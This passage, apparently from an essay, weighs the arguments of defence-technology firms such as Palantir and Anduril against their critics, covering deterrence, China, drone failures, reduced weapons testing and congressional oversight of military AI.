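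Trae Stephens, a co-founder of Anduril, likewise says that responsible investment in defence technology helps to "deter unnecessary wars". Sankar puts more weight on manufacturing, and thinks a country deters enemies by how fast it can make weapons, not by how many it has stockpiled. He says Ukraine used up ten years' production in ten weeks of fighting. Hegseth's memo similarly justified buying software faster as a way to improve systems more quickly than adversaries can adapt.

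Competition with China makes the argument more urgent. Sankar told senators that Xi had ordered the PLA to be ready to invade Taiwan before the end of the decade. According to Sankar's essay, China's largest arms makers earned on average 27 per cent of their revenue from defence in 2023, while the largest American ones earned 73 per cent. Chinese consumer and industrial sales therefore help to pay for military research, as American car sales once did.

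The argument from democracy is the most direct challenge to Mills. Karp and Zamiska hold that a country can go on debating whether to fight while its engineers equip the soldiers it has already sent. Pentagon officials likewise appealed to the authority of elected leaders in the dispute with Anthropic. On this view, when a company keeps its distance from the government, its executives make public decisions themselves by choosing what to withhold, and policy becomes no more democratic.

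### What the critics answer

Schwarz says that "move fast and break things" is not a fit motto for a conscientious military organisation. New weapons deter nobody if they don't work, and Toh and Ayoub give examples of failures. Drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine made frequent errors and were easy to jam. During a Navy exercise off California, drone boats running Anduril's software had such trouble manoeuvring together that the Navy halted the exercise for safety. Anduril said it later fixed the problem, and it agrees that companies should find faults in tests rather than in combat. But Hegseth has halved the staff of the office that oversees major weapons testing, which makes such faults harder to catch.

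González objects that many of the start-ups will fail after taxpayers have helped fund them. Sankar partly agrees, and wants companies to risk their own capital on research instead of charging it to the government. Glickman (2025), in *The War Over Defense Tech*, goes further and argues that firms like Palantir and Anduril threaten the foundations of American industrial policy even as they call for reviving it.

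The critics are suspicious of warnings about China because the danger suits the people describing it. Mills complained in 1956 that leaders were talking about an "emergency" with no foreseeable end. Sankar's essay declares that the United States is "in an undeclared state of emergency". Sarat draws a parallel with 1957, when fear after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, strengthened the power elite of the day. This is a good reason to examine the claims closely, but it doesn't refute them, because arms sellers can also profit from real threats. Sputnik was real, and the PLA is in fact interested in AI.

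The critics' strongest reply is about democracy. Elected leaders can direct the military's use of AI only if they know which systems it is using, and Toh and Ayoub found that the Pentagon often keeps that from Congress. In practice, "elected leaders" has mostly meant the president and his appointees. Karp and Zamiska's argument would be much more convincing if Congress had voted on the two limits Anthropic wanted, whichever way it decided.
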